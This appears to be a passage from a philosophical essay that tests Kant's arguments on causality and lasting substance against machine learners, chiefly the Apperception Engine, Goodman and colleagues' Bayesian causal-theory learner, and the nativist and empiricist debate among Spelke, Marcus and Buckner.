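A related argument concerns substance, the concept of something that lasts while its states change. To perceive a boat moving, rather than one boat vanishing as another appears, we have to take it as one thing whose position changes.

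Pederson (2011), in *Causality and Objectivity*, notes that there is little agreement on what Kant's arguments about causality are or how well they work. The fourth step looks weakest. P. F. Strawson objected in 1966 that it confuses two kinds of necessity. If someone watches a boat drift downstream, their perceptions have to come in the order of the boat's positions, but that doesn't mean the boat had to drift downstream.

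It is also unclear how much the argument would prove if it worked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality* cite Lewis White Beck, who distinguished "every event has some cause" from "the same cause always has the same effect" and thought that Kant was defending only the first. Hutton (2021), in *Kant, Causation and Laws of Nature*, describes a continuing dispute over whether Kant's conclusion also includes universal laws. Vatansever (2018) describes a related dispute over whether Kant meant to answer Hume on induction as well as on causation. The distinction matters for a learner because knowing that every event has a cause wouldn't help it predict anything if no cause ever worked the same way twice.

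### Does the argument apply to a machine?

Kant distinguished how we acquire a concept from what entitles us to use it, and he was mainly concerned with the entitlement. In a 1790 reply to a critic, he denied that the *Critique* allows any innate representations. On his view we acquire the concept of cause, though not from objects, and only the basis for acquiring it is innate. So a network that started from random weights and learned to order events by causal rules would not refute him.

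Kant's argument also doesn't show that such a network is impossible. It rules out one way of acquiring the concept of cause, in which a learner first experiences an objective order and then extracts the concept from it. A network starts with arrays of pixels, which are not experience in Kant's sense. Training could simultaneously produce the ability to represent lasting things and the ability to apply causal rules.

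The third step is also less secure for a learner with thousands of films. Views of a house come in either order, depending on which way the camera pans, but views of a drifting boat nearly always come in the same order. A predictor that uses this statistical difference will make smaller errors. Kant could answer that treating two views as views of *one house* already requires the concept of a lasting thing. This seems right for a person who reasons about the house, but training can adjust a network to use the difference before it has any state that deserves to be called a concept of a house.

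Kant's point about exceptions is harder to answer. A learner can't get rules without exceptions from films alone, so such rules must come from its inductive bias, which some designers have written down.

### A machine with the conditions written in

*Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) describes the Apperception Engine, a program from researchers at DeepMind, Imperial College London and Valencia that looks for a theory behind a short sequence of sensor readings. The program takes a list of symbols, such as "sensor a is on", and searches for objects, starting facts and rules that would reproduce the list. It does not learn by adjusting weights.

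Under a causal rule, if certain things are true now, something else will be true at the next moment. A static rule connects facts at the same moment. Anything true stays true until an incompatible fact replaces it. Rules can't name particular objects, so the engine can use the rule "whatever is on will next be off" but not a rule that applies only to sensor a. Kant's exceptionless generality is therefore built into the language of the engine's theories.

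A theory must also meet four conditions of unity, which the designers built in:

- **Spatial unity:** at every moment, a chain of relations links any two objects. The relations needn't be spatial.
- **Conceptual unity:** every property belongs to a set of alternatives, such as on and off, exactly one of which is true of each object. Relations must obey a similar constraint, for instance that each object has exactly one right-hand neighbour.
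- **Static unity:** the facts at any one moment satisfy all these constraints and the static rules.
- **Temporal unity:** causal rules, which apply to all objects at all times, connect each moment to the next.

One of Evans and colleagues' examples has two sensors and ten moments, with some readings missing:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
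| Sensor a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| Sensor b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

They give three theories that meet all the conditions. The engine favors the theory with the smallest combined number of starting facts and elementary statements in its rules.

| Theory | Starting facts | Statements in rules | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sensor cycles by itself through three hidden states, which make it on, on and off | 4 | 12 | 16 |
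| An unseen sensor c forms a ring with a and b, and each sensor copies its neighbour | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| The sensors move around three fixed cells, two black and one white, and are on when over black | 8 | 9 | 17 |

All three theories fill the gaps in the same way. Both sensors are on at moments 1 and 10, a is off at moment 5, and b is off at moment 9. The theories also agree on every later reading, so no further observations could distinguish them.

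An intervention could show whether sensor b copies sensor a or the two run separately. Suppose someone forces a to be on at moment 2. Then b will be on at moment 3 if it copies a, and off as before if it doesn't. The engine can't make this test, so it chooses between causal claims by counting statements, and the count depends on the vocabulary it starts with. When Evans and colleagues ran the engine on this task, they supplied an extra object, a grid to which every sensor belongs. The engine found one theory with hidden states and another with an unseen sensor, and both have a count of 15.

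The persistence of objects isn't open to revision in this way. Evans and colleagues prove that if an object appears in the data at any moment, it appears at every moment in any theory that meets the conditions. If a soap bubble burst, the theory would have to keep the bubble and give it a new property, such as "burst". The engine thus has a kind of object permanence before it receives any data.

The designers must also build in a basic part of the concept of difference. Unless they state that a sensor can't be both on and off at the same time, the engine can "explain" any sequence by making every reading true all the time.

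### What the conditions achieve

A second paper, *Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020), describes the tests in more detail. One set used cellular automata, rings of 11 cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours'. The others used drum rhythms, nursery tunes and letter puzzles such as "b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d". An answer counted as correct only if every hidden value was right. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

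| | Automata (256 tasks) | Rhythms and tunes (30) | Letters (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full engine | 97.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Without choosing the cheapest theory | 96.7 | 56.6 | 73.3 |
| Without spatial unity | 95.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Without conceptual unity | 5.3 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| Repeating the last reading | 29.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Simple feed-forward network | 15.5 | 1.3 | 17.9 |
| LSTM | 3.3 | 0.0 | 18.7 |

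The engine's success with the automata is impressive because its input did not specify which cells were neighbours. The engine received a relation symbol with no assigned meaning and used that symbol to arrange the cells in a ring. For one automaton, it replaced a table of eight cases with two rules.

The comparison with neural networks is less informative. Each network trained only on the sequence it had to continue, which contained less than 300 bits. On two of the three kinds of task, both networks did worse than repeating the last reading. Evans and colleagues call training on a single sequence the only fair comparison, since the engine also had just that sequence. But the engine had a built-in language for causal theories, and the networks had nothing comparable. The result shows that strong built-in assumptions help when there is hardly any data. It does not show whether a network could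 acquire similar assumptions from many earlier sequences.

The evidence for the unity conditions is weaker than the papers suggest. Both introductions state that performance deteriorates noticeably when any of the four is removed, but the experiments remove only two. Without spatial unity, the engine solved about four fewer of the 256 automata and one fewer of the 30 letter puzzles. Removing conceptual unity was disastrous because, in this engine, a fact lasts until an incompatible one replaces it. If no facts are incompatible, nothing ever stops being true. A learner that handles persistence differently might not need conceptual unity.

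Unity alone doesn't guarantee insight either. Evans and colleagues prove that every sequence has a theory that meets all four conditions, because one can invent a new hidden property for each moment and list what happens at that moment. Such a theory is a lookup table like Blockhead's. The preference for short theories excludes it, but turning that preference off did little harm except in the music tasks, perhaps because the engine tries small vocabularies before large ones anyway.

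Another test looks like a direct test of object permanence, but the designers had built numerical identity into the input. Objects moved along the rows of a grid, each at its own speed, and an "eye" below each column could detect only the lowest object in that column. The engine had to fill in the positions of the hidden objects, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 tasks. Every reading included the moving object's name, so when an object reappeared, the input already identified it as the one that had vanished. The engine still had to work out directions and speeds.

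The engine's rules are also deterministic, which commits it to something like the principle of sufficient reason. Evans and colleagues gave it twenty readings that were all p except for a single q, as if one had been mislabelled. It invented three hidden states that counted up to the odd reading so that a rule could produce it. They then built a version that tolerates mismatches, at a price:

cost = length of theory + β × number of mismatches

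where β sets how much a mismatch counts. On ten simple sequences, this version needed about 30 readings to reach full accuracy, compared with 10 for the original. But it still got 88% right when 30% of the readings were wrong, whereas the original fell to chance as soon as there was any noise.

### Learning what a cause is

The Apperception Engine learns particular causal rules but not the idea of a causal rule. In *Learning a Theory of Causality*, Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum (2010) asked whether a learner could acquire more of that idea from evidence. They focused on the principle that lets people learn from interventions, which is that some events come from outside a system and so reveal something about what happens inside it.

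Their learner considers possible laws about a relation R, where R(x, y) means that y depends directly on x. The laws also use a label A, which has no meaning at the start, and two observable features of variables:

| Law | In words |
|---|---|
| 1 | An A-variable depends on nothing |
| 2 | At most one variable depends on an A-variable |
| 3 | Anything with feature 1 is an A-variable |
| 4 | Anything with feature 2 is an A-variable |
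| 5 | Any two variables are directly linked |
| 6 | No variables are linked |
| 7 | At most one variable depends on any given variable |
| 8 | Each variable depends on at most one other |
| 9 | If y depends on x and z on y, then z depends directly on x |
| 10 | Nothing depends on an A-variable |
| 11 | Each variable depends on at most one that is not an A-variable |

A theory is any combination of up to five laws that some causal system could satisfy, which gives 691 theories. In the main experiment, the correct theory consists of laws 1, 2 and 3. Together they make A the concept of an intervention and provide a way to recognise one. Feature 2 is a distraction, like "happened in the morning".

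The data came from 50 separate systems, each with four variables that could be linked in 543 ways. In each system, one variable was an intervention. The learner started with equal confidence in all 691 theories and revised it by Bayes' rule:

P(T given D) ∝ P(T) × Πₛ Σ P(Dₛ given R) P(A, R given T)

For each system s, the calculation scores how well each possible set of links R explains the data Dₛ, weights each score by how likely R is under theory T, and adds the weighted scores. It then multiplies the sums for all systems.

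In most runs, the learner ranked the correct theory highest after fewer than 30 observations of each system. At that point it was usually still unsure how the variables in particular systems were linked. By around 60 observations per system, it worked out those links as well as a learner given the correct theory from the start.

A learner can acquire the general principle before the particular cases because evidence for the principle multiplies across systems. If each system's data favour the correct theory over a rival by only 1.2 to 1, fifty systems together favour it by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,000 to 1. The evidence for the links within one system comes only from that system's data. Goodman and colleagues call this effect the blessing of abstraction. It depends on seeing a variety of systems. Learning was very slow with only five systems, but with 500 it caught up with the other conditions after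 three observations of each system.

In the simulations, the program learned abstract knowledge before it had the specific knowledge that seems to support it. This weakens a common argument for innateness, which holds that abstract knowledge can't have been learned if a child has it first. But the simulations show only what an ideal learner could do. The program checked every theory against every possible set of links, which isn't a realistic account of how a child learns.

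### What the learner was given

The word "theory" overstates what was achieved. The researchers supplied a logical language with "all", "not" and "at most one", as well as the relation R, which they assumed is directed, never runs in a circle and shows up in the data as conditional probabilities. The learner therefore started with the idea of one thing depending on another, which Kant could fairly call the most important part, and learned how interventions fit into it.

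The setup also built in the assumption that the four observed variables had no hidden common cause, because links could run only between those variables. The researchers wrote the eleven laws themselves, including the correct ones, and generated the data from the correct theory.

Learning also depended on perceptual cues. In the main experiment, feature 1 marked every intervention perfectly, and without such a cue learning was extremely slow. But two features that each marked only a quarter of the interventions worked nearly as well as one that marked them all. Goodman and colleagues suggest that infants might have several crude cues of this kind, such as a feeling of having done something themselves or a tendency to notice when another agent acts.

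The feeling of having done something resembles the feeling of effort, which Hume dismissed as what we *mean* by a cause because a billiard ball makes no effort. The feeling can still serve as a cue if it coincides with interventions often enough to help a learner discover what those interventions have in common. The learner can then apply the result to billiard balls.

Goodman and colleagues call their position minimal nativism, the view that the mind starts with powerful general machinery for learning and a few weak, specific cues. They cite as support the finding that children at 24 months are still better at recognising a possible intervention when an agent carries it out, when the objects touch, or when an adult describes the event in causal language. A child with a complete innate concept of intervention shouldn't need such help, though it might have the concept and still find it hard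 to apply.

Katja Ried and colleagues describe a simpler system, one without a logical language, in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables in a complex environment*. Their agent is rewarded for correctly predicting the results of experiments on various objects. The results depend on properties that the agent can't observe. Its memory is a small network of nodes, with a middle layer between what it observes and what it predicts. With practice, nodes in the middle layer come to stand for values of the unobserved properties, which helps the agent apply what it has learned to new cases.

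The designers of this agent didn't tell it which hidden properties there were, but they gave it the middle layer for representing them and an environment already divided into objects and experiments. Like Goodman and colleagues' learner, it discovers what fills a role that someone else provided.

### Nativists and moderate empiricists

Nearly everyone now accepts that the mind starts with some built-in structure, but they disagree about what kind. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke gives a detailed nativist account in *What Babies Know* (2022), arguing that infants have six systems of core knowledge, for objects, places, number, geometric forms, agents and social beings. These systems are ancient, shared with other animals, and limited in what they represent. The object system represents bodies as things that hold together, move on continuous paths and affect each other on contact. Children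 later go far beyond core knowledge, partly by using language to combine information from the separate systems.

Spelke has also long argued that people can learn about a kind of thing only if they can already single out things of that kind. Her argument resembles Kant's, but it is about how the mind actually develops, so experiments can test it directly. Venkatesh and colleagues' motion-predicting network is a counterexample, at least for machines, because it learned from video to single out movable objects.

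Marcus makes the nativist case for machines. In a 2018 paper, *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, he pointed out that the creators of a game-playing program had presented it as learning from scratch, though they had built in a method of searching through possible moves. He also listed ten things he thought a general learner should start with, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality, and the distinction between a type and its instances, which a learner needs in order to count two identical balls as two. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he argued for hybrid systems that combine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning.

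His claim can mean that a learner will never acquire these concepts unless someone builds them in, or only that building them in makes learning faster and more reliable. Networks that compare new objects without a built-in operation for "same" count against the stronger reading. The Apperception Engine supports the weaker reading, at least for short, tidy sequences of symbols.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends the other side in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2024). His moderate empiricism allows a mind to start with a good deal of general structure, including faculties such as perception, memory, imagination and attention that work on any subject matter, but no innate ideas about particular subjects. Buckner finds this view in the historical empiricists, including Hume, and argues that critics of deep learning often attack a blank-slate view that these philosophers never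 held. He sees parts of modern networks as rough models of the faculties the empiricists described. On this view, a designer can add attention or memory to a network without conceding anything to nativism.

The distinction between general and specific structure works quite well for objects. A system for solid bodies that move on continuous paths is specific to one kind of thing and is little use for following a tune or a proof. If learners need such a system from the start, Spelke, not Buckner, is right.

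It works less well for causes. Goodman and colleagues stress that evidence for a theory of causality accumulates quickly because the theory applies to every subject, from physics to other people's behaviour. A built-in relation of dependence would therefore be as general as a memory. Marcus would count it as innate knowledge of causality, while a moderate empiricist could accept the same relation as part of a general faculty for learning. Even if they agreed on every line of the program, they could still dispute whether the concept of cause had been built in.
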